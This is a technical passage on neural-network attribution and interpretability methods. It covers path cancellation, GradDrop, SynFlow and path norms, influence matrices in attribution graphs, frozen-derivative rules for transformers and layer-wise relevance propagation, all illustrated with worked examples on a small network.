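To see whether the silent neuron was typical, Liu and colleagues compared gross and net contributions for all 128 units in the first hidden layer, across 10 image classes and 10 output scores. They computed each unit's gross contribution once from its 128 outgoing connections and once from its 16,384 paths. The ratio of gross to net was roughly three times as large for paths as for connections. Some units with a small net contribution had strong paths that cancelled, while others had only weak paths.

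Dividing a contribution into smaller parts leaves its net value the same and cannot lower its gross value. In the small network, the gross contribution is 1.5 for the units a1 and a2, 4.5 for b1 and b2, and 5.5 for the four paths, while the net is always 1.5. The ratio of gross to net therefore depends on the level of detail, and ratios from different levels aren't comparable.

The ratio rises by a factor of three, which is less than it would if the paths had random signs and equal sizes. Each connection in the MNIST network divides into 128 paths, so the factor would then be about √128, or 11. It would still be 8 if half the units in the last hidden layer were off. Random signs would give a factor of three if each connection had only nine paths of equal size.

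Liu and colleagues also analysed a convolutional network that predicts the responses of 36 cells in a mouse retina. It has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, which gives 256 channel-level routes to each cell. Across the cells, the median ratio of gross to net contribution was 6.2, with a range from 2.7 to 12.8, and negative contributions made up 45% of the gross total. For random signs, the square-root rule predicts a ratio of about 16, so here too the real network had less cancellation than predicted. Each route sums over all positions within a channel, so the ratio does not capture any cancellation between positions. The median also depended somewhat on the baseline, at 6.4 with a black screen and 8.2 with a grey one.

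The third architecture was ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier. For two chosen layers, a path can pass through an attention head in both, one, or neither. With layers 1 and 5, the positive and negative contributions of paths through heads in both layers largely cancelled, leaving a small net contribution for all four image classes tested. With layers 1 and 10, nearly all of the output came from paths that bypassed the heads in both layers. The amount of cancellation therefore depends on the choice of layers.

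Liu and colleagues compared the ratio across what they call random network initialisations, which are three MNIST networks trained from different random starting weights. The distributions nearly coincide, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of starting weights. In the retinal model, two networks trained from different starting weights also had similar ratios, 3.0 and 3.1 for the same cell. The MNIST comparison can't show whether training increases or reduces cancellation, because it included no untrained networks.

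### Finding the strongest paths

Listing every path is impossible in all but small networks, so Liu and colleagues developed a search for those with the largest absolute contributions:

1. For each point on the line from the baseline to the input, a backward sweep finds the largest product of derivatives, in absolute value, that any route from each unit to the output can have.
2. The search builds paths from the input onwards. It multiplies the derivatives so far by the value from the sweep and adds up the results over the points, which gives an upper limit for every way of finishing the path.
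3. It always extends the unfinished path with the highest limit. When a finished path has a larger contribution than every remaining limit, no other path can beat it.

On a laptop, the search took 11 minutes to find the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in a network with 12 hidden layers. The search is not guaranteed to stay fast in larger networks. For GPT-2 small, storing the neuron-level derivatives between one pair of layers would take 2.5 terabytes.

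The strongest paths may also be too many to read. In the MNIST network, fewer than 0.1% of all paths accounted for half of the output, compared with about 1% of the connections in a layer and nearly 10% of the neurons. Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of paths. But the network has 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% is 1.6 million, whereas 10% of the neurons in a layer is about 13. Paths help explain why a particular unit has a small score, but they don't give a shorter description of the whole network.

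### Direct and indirect effects in transformers

In a transformer, later layers often compensate for a change in an earlier one, so a component's indirect effect, which passes through those layers, tends to oppose its direct effect. Kramár and colleagues identify this cancellation as one of two causes of false negatives in attribution patching, along with saturation. The indirect effect passes through more nonlinear steps, such as the softmax and GELU, so its estimate is more prone to error. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small percentage error in the indirect estimate can make the estimated total effect many times too small.

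Their remedy, GradDrop, is the second part of AtP*. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, so that the cancelling routes no longer all appear in the same sum. For a model with L layers:

1. Run the clean and the corrupted prompt and save the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer and run a backward pass on the clean prompt with the gradient at that layer's output set to zero, at all token positions. This removes every path through the layer's attention heads or MLP and keeps the paths that bypass them.
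3. Multiply each component's change in activation by its new gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, which gives L estimates per component.
5. Add up the absolute values of the L estimates and divide by L − 1. With several prompt pairs, average the results.

The divisor is L − 1 because one of the estimates is always zero. Blocking the layer that contains the component removes all of the component's paths. A component with only a direct effect gets the same estimate from each of the other L − 1 passes, so its score doesn't change.

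In a four-layer model, suppose the component with a direct effect of 10 and an estimated indirect effect of −9.9 has its whole indirect effect pass through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking either of the others gives 0.1. The GradDrop score is 10.2/3 = 3.4, compared with 0.1 from ordinary attribution patching and a real effect of 1. The component is no longer easy to miss, but 3.4 is a poor estimate of its effect, so GradDrop scores are better suited to choosing which components to patch than to estimating their effects.

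GradDrop helps less in deeper models, because only one of its L estimates avoids the cancellation. With 36 layers, the same component scores 0.38. GradDrop also can't separate paths that cancel within one layer. Both paths through a1 run through the b-layer, so blocking that layer removes both, and a1 still scores 0.

The method adds L backward passes to attribution patching, or about half as many if intermediate results are reused. It needs no further forward passes, and it combines easily with the softmax repair, which only needs the new gradients. For 36 layers, this is still far less computation than patching every neuron, but the addition is noticeable, and it is wasted if there are no false negatives to recover.

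### What GradDrop recovered

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the MLP neurons of Pythia-12B, using a clean prompt about Barcelona and Spain and a corrupted one about Beijing and China. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that attribution patching had missed. To check whether cancellation had caused these misses, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios for the three worst false negatives were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77.

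The ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 fit the explanation well, because a direct effect can exceed the total effect only if the indirect effects oppose it. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect. If cancellation affected its score, the opposing signals must have taken different indirect routes, and this ratio doesn't measure cancellation between those routes. The direct evidence for the mechanism therefore comes from two neurons on one prompt pair.

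GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair, and attribution patching takes absolute values before averaging, so a component that scores near zero on one pair can still score high overall. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for single prompt pairs. For larger sets of prompts, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for MLP neurons.

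### Later work on the errors

More recent studies treat cancellation as one of several sources of error and try to detect or correct the errors directly. Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides by the first-order estimate, so it rises when cancellation makes that estimate small. The score flagged a GPT-2 head whose effect attribution patching had underestimated by a factor of 4.4, but the case doesn't show that cancellation was responsible. An estimate of exactly zero, like the one for a1, counts as unreliable by definition, but the second-order correction leaves it at zero.

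*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* finds that the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. The sum of such errors grows in proportion to their number, rather than as its square root, as it would if the signs were random. The proposed method patches a small sample of components and adds their median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

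With 256 exact measurements per layer, the shared correction reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26% compared with using the same time only to check the largest estimates. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction also does little to fix false negatives, because a neuron whose score has cancelled to nearly zero receives the same adjustment as the many neurons that really have no effect.

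A component's errors also tend to recur across prompts for the same task, so averaging over prompts doesn't remove them all. In two Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the researchers measured errors on some prompts and used them to correct the average scores of attention heads on others. This reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79% for factual completions, but in one of the models it increased the error by 52% when the task was to complete a sentence with the right name. The researchers suspect a bias in their choice of heads to measure, since they favoured heads with large estimates. On the factual task, they measured only 13 to 18% of the heads. A head whose contributions cancel has a small estimate, so it is unlikely to have been measured.

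## Magnitudes and logarithms

Contributions of opposite sign don't cancel if one takes their absolute values before adding them. Backpropagation adds the signed contributions of all the paths through a connection, so taking the absolute value of the final score can't recover what has already cancelled.

In the small network from the first section, the connection from x to a1 carries one path that contributes +2 and one that contributes −2. Its gradient-times-weight score is 0, and so is the absolute value of that score. Taking the absolute value of each path contribution first gives the connection a score of 4. The totals at the three cuts differ too:

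| Cut | Absolute values of the finished scores | Absolute values path by path |
|---|---|---|
| x to the a-layer | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 |
| a-layer to b-layer | 2 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 2 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5 |
| b-layer to y | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 |

The methods agree at the middle cut because each connection there carries only one path. The path-by-path total is the gross contribution of the whole network, and it is the same at every cut because every path crosses each cut exactly once. When the total is taken from finished scores, a layer's total may be low only because more contributions have cancelled inside its connections.

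### One pass with absolute weights

Path-by-path magnitudes don't require a list of paths. The size of a product is the product of the sizes of its factors, so replacing the input and every weight with their absolute values makes every path contribution positive. An ordinary forward pass then adds them up:

- a1 = 1·2 = 2 and a2 = 0.5·2 = 1
- b1 = 2 + 1 = 3 and b2 = 2·2 + 1·1 = 5
- y = 3 + 0.5·5 = 5.5

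A backward pass through the same altered network gives a derivative of 2 at a1 and 1.5 at a2. Multiplying these derivatives by the values 2 and 1 gives gross contributions of 4 and 1.5. This takes no more computation than the signed score.

The altered network must keep the same units switched on as the original. Suppose the weight from a2 to b2 were −5 instead of −1. In the original network, b2 would receive 4 − 5 = −1 and stay off, leaving only the paths through b1, which contribute 2 and 1. With absolute weights, b2 would receive 9, switch on and add 4.5 to the total. To avoid this, we record which units are off in the original run and hold them at zero in the altered one.

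### SynFlow

Tanaka and colleagues use an absolute path sum that needs no data. For a layered network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the SynFlow objective is:

R = 1ᵀ · |W_L| · … · |W₂| · |W₁| · 1

Each 1 stands for a vector of ones, and the bars make every weight positive. Frankle and colleagues list the steps in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020): replace all weights with their absolute values, feed in an input of ones, add up the outputs, compute the gradient of this sum, and multiply each weight by its gradient. Every signal is positive, so no ReLU outputs zero.

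In the small network, an input of 1 gives a1 = 1, a2 = 0.5, b1 = 1.5, b2 = 2.5 and R = 2.75. The scores at each of the three cuts add up to 2.75, as the conservation theorem requires. A weight's score is the product of three factors: the total strength of the routes from the inputs to the weight's source, the size of the weight, and the total strength of the routes from its target to the outputs. For the connection from a1 to b2, this is 1·2·0.5 = 1. SynFlow extends pruning by magnitude, because a large weight scores highly only if strong weights also connect it to the inputs and outputs.

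The objective measures how strongly the weights connect the inputs to the outputs, but not how much the output depends on any particular input. A unit that is off for every real image can still have a high SynFlow score. This suits SynFlow's purpose of preventing layer collapse. Tanaka and colleagues compared SynFlow with random, magnitude, SNIP and GraSP pruning on 12 combinations of image classifiers and datasets. SynFlow performed best when fewer than about 3% of the weights remained, while SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better when more remained. SynFlow takes 100 rounds of scoring, but each round needs only one artificial input. In the same comparison, SNIP used 1,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for the much larger ImageNet.

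Mathematicians call the SynFlow objective the L1 path norm. If no input changes by more than d, the output can't change by more than d times the path norm. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extend this bound to networks with biases, skip connections and max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several signals. They show that the pass with absolute weights gives the wrong path norm if a network contains max-pooling. If two routes of strength 3 and 5 enter a pooling unit, they should add 8 to the path norm, but the unit passes on only 5. Replacing the maximum with a sum before running the pass corrects this.

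An older limit takes the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit in each layer and multiplies these sums together. In the small network, this gives 1·3·1.5 = 4.5, compared with a path norm of 2.75. Gonon and colleagues show that the older limit can be arbitrarily high even when the path norm is zero, because it does not depend on whether the strong weights in neighbouring layers connect to each other.

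Still, the path norm can be a very loose limit. In the small network, the output never changes faster than 0.75 times the input. Gonon and colleagues also used the path norm to bound how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. For ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the bound was about 30 orders of magnitude too high. Pruning the network lowered it by up to 13 orders of magnitude. The other factors in the bound grow slowly, so the path norm probably accounts for most of the excess. That would fit the earlier estimate that cancellation grows with depth.

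### The influence matrix

In a deep network, the absolute path sum can become dominated by signals that cancelled long before the output. Anthropic's attribution graphs use a version that limits this. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw these graphs to show how a language model chose a token on one prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors that the features leave unexplained, and the logits of likely next tokens. Each edge is the direct linear contribution of one node to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers need a measure of each node's influence on the logits by all routes together:

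1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide the edges entering each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
3. Compute B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Average the rows of B that belong to logits, weighting each by the probability of its token.

A² contains the strengths of all routes with two edges, A³ contains those with three, and so on. The graph has no loops, so the series ends with the graph's longest route, and one matrix inverse gives the whole sum.

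In the small network, y receives 3 from b1 and −1.5 from b2, so their shares are 2/3 and 1/3. The unit b1 receives 2 from a1 and 1 from a2, giving 2/3 and 1/3 again, and b2 receives 4 and −1, giving 0.8 and 0.2. The influence of each first-layer unit on y is then:

- a1: (2/3)·(2/3) + (1/3)·0.8 ≈ 0.71
- a2: (2/3)·(1/3) + (1/3)·0.2 ≈ 0.29

The absolute path sums of 4 and 1.5 give slightly different shares, 73% and 27%, because the two methods treat b2 differently. The inputs to b2, +4 and −1, total 5 in absolute value but sum to 3. The path sum passes on the absolute total, while the influence matrix weights b2 by what it actually sends to y and then divides that share between a1 and a2.

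The difference is much larger when signals cancel more strongly. Suppose one unit receives +100 and −99, another receives a single signal of 1, and both pass on their value of 1 with the same weight. The path sum attributes 199/200 of the total to paths through the first unit, whereas the influence matrix gives each unit half. Dividing at each node therefore stops cancelled signals from inflating the importance of everything before them.

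Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking the absolute value. In the small network, this would remove b2's connection to y, and therefore both routes through b2, including the one from a2 that raises the output. The influence of a1 and a2 would then be 2/3 and 1/3.

With no biases or error nodes, the influence across every cut adds up to 1. In a real attribution graph, the total decreases closer to the input because error nodes have no incoming edges through which to trace influence further back. In one published example, 61% of the influence traces back to the prompt's tokens.

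By default, pruning by influence keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

To test the scores, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. Influence predicted the change in the model's output better than direct edges or activation did. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the absolute value of the change in the second feature when the first was ablated. They used the absolute value because influence has no sign. The result therefore supports influence as a measure of strength, but can't show whether one feature excites or suppresses another.

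### Averages over data

Contributions can also cancel when one averages over many inputs. Taking absolute values first prevented this in the pruning tests on LLaMA-2-7B.

In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Apollo Research uses squares instead. The researchers use integrated gradients to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. They then take the root mean square (RMS) over all inputs and token positions, which is the square root of the average squared attribution. They call this the simplest option beyond a plain sum. A connection that contributes +3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half scores 3 instead of 0.

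The RMS gives rare, strong effects more weight than a mean absolute value does. A connection that contributes 10 on one input in a hundred and nothing on the others has an RMS of 1 but a mean absolute value of only 0.1. This fits Apollo Research's aim of finding groups of features that interact strongly, even if only on a few inputs.

RMS scores don't satisfy completeness, because they don't always add up to the unit's value. Suppose a unit receives 3 from one connection on half the inputs and 3 from another connection on the other half. Its value is always 3, but each connection has an RMS of about 2.1, so the scores add up to about 4.2. Apollo Research accepts this limitation and reports finding no case in which an obviously important feature scored zero, as long as the features were well chosen.

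Squaring each input's score doesn't undo cancellation between paths on a single input. The unit a1 has a signed score of 0 for y on every input, so its RMS over any dataset is also 0. Apollo Research's scores avoid the cancellation in this example because they only measure effects on the next layer, where a1 contributes 2 to b1 and 4 to b2.

### Logarithms and the strongest path

A logarithm turns the product of magnitudes along a path into a sum. On the path from x through a1 and b2 to y, the factors have magnitudes 2, 1, 2 and 0.5, so the path's magnitude is their product, 2. Their base-2 logarithms are 1, 0, 1 and −1, which add up to 1, the base-2 logarithm of 2.

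Finding the strongest path then becomes a shortest-path problem, in which each connection's length is minus the logarithm of its derivative's size, so stronger connections are shorter. Some lengths are negative, which rules out common methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm. But if the network has no loops, a single backward sweep like the one in Liu and colleagues' path search finds the shortest path.

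Du and colleagues show that backpropagation can find the strongest path without logarithms if it takes the maximum where paths meet instead of adding. This takes time proportional to the number of connections. They apply the maximum to signed derivatives, to find the path with the most positive effect, and mention absolute values as a variant.

A backward sweep that keeps the maximum signed derivative at each node can pick the wrong path. Suppose two routes leave a node with derivatives of 2 and −3, and the connection into the node has a derivative of −1. The full paths have derivatives of −2 and +3, but the sweep keeps 2, discards −3 and ends with −2. With absolute values, it keeps 3 and finds the path with the larger magnitude. To find the most positive path, the sweep would have to keep both the highest and the lowest signed value at each node.

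Du and colleagues first tested the method on a one-layer transformer they trained to detect whether the first number in a list appears again. As they expected, the strongest paths ran mainly through the query of the first number and the key of its repeat. They then traced paths in a six-layer version of BERT on 670 sentences that require a singular or plural verb. For the subject of the sentence, the strongest paths mostly bypassed attention until the last layer, where 76% of the gradient they carried ran through the keys. The paths found in BERT may not be the strongest, because the signed search can miss the most positive path.

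Logarithms can also measure how evenly the output is spread over paths. *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling* (2019) divides each path's absolute weight by the total, which gives a probability distribution over paths. Du and colleagues compute the entropy of such a distribution, using derivatives as path weights. The entropy is minus the sum of p·log p, where p is a path's share. In the small network, the shares are 4/11, 4/11, 2/11 and 1/11, and the entropy is 1.82 bits, the same as for about 3.5 equally strong paths. One sweep is enough to compute it if each connection carries both its magnitude m and the value m·log m.

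The researchers expected harder tasks to use more paths and so have higher entropy, but experiments with two-layer transformers clearly contradicted this. Computing the gradient, strongest path and entropy for one sentence could take several minutes in BERT, because they had written their own software for clarity rather than speed.

### Very large and very small numbers

In a deep network, a product of derivatives can become so small that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. For example, twenty factors of 0.001 give 10⁻⁶⁰. The base-10 logarithm of this product is −60, which is easy to store.

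The log-sum-exp trick adds two magnitudes stored as logarithms by factoring out the larger one. For 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻⁶¹, the logarithm of the sum is −60 + log₁₀(1 + 0.1), or about −59.96. Ordinary addition would give the same sum if it had unlimited precision.

*Playing the Network Backward* adds a setting called the temperature, τ, to this formula:

τ · log Σ exp(q/τ)

Here each q is the logarithm of a magnitude. At τ = 1, the result is the logarithm of the ordinary sum, and as τ approaches 0, it approaches the logarithm of the largest term. The temperature τ also controls how the method divides attribution among a unit's inputs, with lower temperatures giving the largest input a greater share. For example, the unit b1 receives 2 from a1 and 1 from a2, so a1 gets 59% of the attribution at τ = 2, 67% at τ = 1 and 80% at τ = 0.5.

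### Comparing whole networks

Logarithms have a different role in neural architecture search, where researchers try to pick a good network design without training every candidate. One approach scores each untrained design by adding up the SynFlow scores of all its weights. In a plain layered network, every layer has the same total, so this sum equals the path norm times the number of layers. *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (2020) concludes that the score favours designs with more layers, and explains that adding a layer increases both the number of weights and the expected score of each.

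SynFlow also requires turning off batch normalisation, which can make the gradients orders of magnitude larger than the weights. Cavagnero, Robbiano and colleagues (2022), in *FreeREA*, therefore compress each gradient before multiplying it by its weight. For a weight w with SynFlow gradient g, the LogSynflow score is:

|w| · log(g + 1)

A design's score is a sum over all its weights. The gain comes from reducing the influence of the largest gradients within that sum, since taking the logarithm of only the final total would not change the ranking of designs.

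On three image datasets in NATS-Bench, a collection of network designs with known test accuracy, LogSynflow raised the rank correlation with accuracy from 0.75–0.77 to 0.78–0.81. On another collection, NAS-Bench-101, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.45. *Entropic Score metric* (2023) later used LogSynflow only to choose a network's size, and used a different score to choose its structure.

These results concern ranking designs, and LogSynflow is less suitable for scoring connections within one network. In the small network, its totals at the three cuts are 1.56, 2.13 and 1.54, so conservation no longer holds. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also changes the score, although the network still computes the same function.

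### Why logarithms don't prevent cancellation

The absolute value, rather than any of these uses of the logarithm, prevents cancellation. If we add the contributions of a1 first, +2 and −2 give 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Taking the logarithm first doesn't work either, because −2 has no real logarithm, so the absolute value has to come before both steps.

Averaging the logarithms of path magnitudes creates a new problem, because one very weak path can dominate the average. The four paths in the small network have magnitudes of 2, 2, 1 and 0.5. Their base-2 logarithms average 0.25, which corresponds to a typical magnitude of 1.19. If the weakest path shrinks to about one trillionth, its logarithm falls from −1 to −40 and the average falls to −9.5. The typical magnitude is then 0.0014, although the other three paths haven't changed and the sum of the magnitudes has only fallen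 from 5.5 to 5.

If a path is completely off, the logarithm of its magnitude is minus infinity, and so is the average. Setting a minimum magnitude avoids the infinity but makes the result depend on an arbitrary minimum. With one path off, a minimum of one millionth gives a typical magnitude of 0.045, and a minimum of one trillionth gives 0.0014. Adding the magnitudes before taking the logarithm avoids this problem because a path near zero adds almost nothing to the sum.

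### What magnitudes lose

Absolute values count contributions that really do cancel. If a unit affects the output only through two linear routes with weights of +1 and −1, no change to the unit can affect the output, yet its absolute path sum may be large. In the small network, magnitudes even reverse the order that ablation gives:

| Measure | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed score | 0 | 1.5 |
| Absolute path sum | 4 | 1.5 |
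| Influence | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Fall in y when ablated | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The signed score does not capture the effect of ablating a1, and the absolute sum is eight times the actual effect. Magnitudes therefore help to avoid overlooking a component, but they give a poor estimate of the effect of removing it.

Magnitudes also don't show the direction of an effect, so parts that suppress an answer look the same as parts that promote it. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) raise this objection to information flow routes, an earlier method that traces absolute contributions backward through a transformer. Their method, UNPACK, keeps the signs. When they tested it in GPT-2 small on prompts like the one about John and Mary, the first mention of the repeated name kept strong credit for promoting that name, while the second lost it. The pattern was absent when all three names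 were different. This fits earlier findings that the model uses the repetition to rule the name out.

Keeping the signs brings back the problem of small totals. If signals of +100 and −99 produce a value of 1, dividing that value's credit in proportion to the signed signals gives them +100 and −99 times the credit. Chen and colleagues prevent this by setting a soft lower limit on the number they divide by, so the total credit is only approximately conserved. The influence matrix doesn't need this limit, because no signal is larger than the sum of the absolute signals.

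One can also keep the positive and negative totals separate, as *Playing the Network Backward* does by giving each unit two states, one for each sign, and switching between them whenever a path crosses a negative weight. The same totals can be computed from an ordinary pass, which gives the net contribution, and a pass with absolute weights, which gives the gross contribution. The positive total is half the sum of gross and net, and the negative total is half their difference. For a1, both totals are 2. For a2, they are 1.5 and 0, so a2 only raises y. Even with both totals, one can't predict that ablating a1 lowers y by 0.5.

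## Changing the derivative rules

In a ReLU network without biases, the Jacobian times the input already equals the output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, notes that earlier researchers used this property to interpret networks that remove noise from images. For each image, the Jacobian is the exact linear filter the network applied to it. The filter can change between images because different units switch on.

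Transformers don't have this property, but changing the backward pass can restore it. The forward pass runs as usual. The backward pass then freezes some of the values from that run, treating them as constants. Each score is still a signal times a derivative, but the derivative is now that of a simplified network whose remaining operations are linear.

### What to freeze

Five parts of a transformer can stop the scores from adding up to the output:

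| Part | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Scaling the input doesn't change the output, so the scores total zero | Freeze the number it divides by |
| GELU and SiLU | The slope differs from the ratio of output to input | Write the function as z times a multiplier and freeze the multiplier |
| Attention | The attention weights depend on the same input as the values they multiply | Freeze the attention weights |
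| Gated MLPs | Multiplying two signals doubles the total | Freeze one signal, or halve both derivatives |
| Biases | They add signal partway through | Give each bias its own score |

Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, is a simple case of normalisation. Let R be the first entry of the result, 0.6. Multiplying each input by its ordinary derivative gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which total zero. Treating the length as a constant gives scores of 0.6 and 0, which add up to R. But the second input does affect R, since setting it to zero shortens the vector to length 3 and raises R to 1. Its score is 0 because it affects R only through the length, which was held constant.

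For GELU at z = 1, freezing the multiplier lowers the score from 1.08 to 0.84, the function's output. SiLU is a similar function that multiplies z by the sigmoid of z, so its multiplier is the sigmoid.

Golden applied these changes to several families of open language models whose linear layers have no biases. Multiplying the altered Jacobian by the token embeddings reproduced the model's final vector with an error of about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and about one in a thousand in 16-bit. The ordinary Jacobian didn't reproduce the vector. The match holds only for the input used to compute the Jacobian, because any other input has different frozen values.

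Attributions can add up exactly to the output and still credit the wrong signals. If y is the product of two signals with values 2 and 3, freezing either one gives all 6 to the other, and the total is exact in both cases. In the gated MLPs of Llama 3, Golden freezes the whole output of the SiLU, so the gate signal gets no credit however much it changes the result.

### The edges of an attribution graph

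Anthropic's attribution graphs freeze attention and normalisation, and replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and adds to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It becomes active if its input, the preactivation, exceeds a threshold. The features are nodes in the graph, so their nonlinear steps happen inside the nodes and everything between the nodes can be linear.

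Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With its largest transcoder in place of the MLPs, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts. When they build a graph for one prompt, they therefore add error nodes for the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses, and copy the attention weights and normalisation denominators from the original run. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

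The edge from a source feature to a target feature is the source's activation times a linear weight. The weight comes from a backward pass:

1. Start with the target's encoder vector, which determines how strongly each direction in the stream drives the target.
2. Carry this vector back through the residual stream and the attention heads, with the attention weights and denominators frozen and the routes through MLPs blocked.
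3. At each layer where the source adds to the stream, take the dot product with the source's decoder vector, which is what the source adds there per unit of activation. The sum of these products is the weight.
4. Multiply the weight by the source's activation.

Suppose a source feature has an activation of 4 and adds 0.5 to the stream per unit of activation. A head moves 0.75 of this to a later token, the normalisations on the way divide it by 3, and the target multiplies it by 2. The weight is 0.5·0.75·2/3 = 0.25 and the edge is 4·0.25 = 1. If the signal can take several routes through different heads, the weight is the sum over all the routes.

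Apart from any bias, the edges entering a feature add up to its preactivation, but because of the threshold, removing an edge can change the activation by more than the edge's value. If the incoming edges total 2.5 and the threshold is 2, the feature's activation is 2.5. Removing an edge of 1 leaves 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0.

Matching the original model's output also doesn't guarantee that the corrected model works the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it farther away. They therefore check their graphs by changing features in the original model.

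### How attention patterns form

The graphs show what information an attention head moves, but freezing the attention weights hides why it moves that information from one token rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) says that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts. One example is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it found the right token to copy.

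The missing step is a product. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens is a dot product between a query and a key, so it depends on one token's residual stream times another's. If each stream is a sum of features, one can multiply out the product:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ·bⱼ·(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query token, and bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key token. The vectors uᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of these features, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the terms add up to the head's score.

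Connecting these scores to the graph also requires knowing which heads carry each edge. Features many layers apart can interact through chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The part of an edge that passes through attention is then a sum with one term per head. However, the part that passes through an MLP is no longer linear, and its score may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

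For the second "Aunt" in the example, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers tested this by reducing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" only in the key calculations of 3 to 10% of the heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. In a French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small), suppressing "opposite" features in the queries made the model predict words such as "peu" and "faible" instead of "grand" (big).

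These experiments support the explanation for the chosen prompts, but the method explains the score before the softmax, not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions at those tokens, but have to look for the important ones by hand.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, states the same idea as rules for dividing up a total. It starts with the output as the total relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. Three rules cover most of a network:

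- **Linear layer:** each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to the signals they sent.
- **Nonlinearity:** all the relevance of the output goes to the input.
- **Product of two signals:** each signal gets half.

In the small network from the first section, b1 and b2 contribute +3 and −1.5 to the output y = 1.5, so these are their relevances. The inputs to b2 are 4 from a1 and −1 from a2, so a1 receives 4/3 of b2's relevance, which is −2, and a2 receives −1/3 of it, which is +0.5. The unit b1 passes +2 to a1 and +1 to a2. The totals are 0 for a1 and 1.5 for a2. For a ReLU network, the basic rules give the same result as the ordinary gradient times the activation, so the contributions through a1 still cancel.

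A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number ε to the size of the sum that each unit divides by. In the earlier example, with signals of +100 and −99, setting ε to 1 halves their shares from 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance to 50 and −49.5 times, but half of the relevance is lost. Another variant, the γ-rule, gives positive signals more weight.

The rule for products came later. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the original method didn't cover operations that multiply signals, and extended it to a type of normalisation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers applied the rules inside attention blocks but not in the MLPs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026)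 writes the full procedure as the input times a gradient with modified local Jacobians, so one backward pass can compute it.

The rules for nonlinearities and products work together in a gated neuron, which applies SiLU to a gate signal and multiplies the result by an up signal. If the gate signal is 2 and the up signal is 2.5, SiLU multiplies the gate signal by 0.88, so the neuron's output is 0.88·2·2.5 = 4.4.

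| Method | Gate signal | Up signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative times signal | 5.5 | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| Freeze the multiplier 0.88 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Freeze it and halve both derivatives | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
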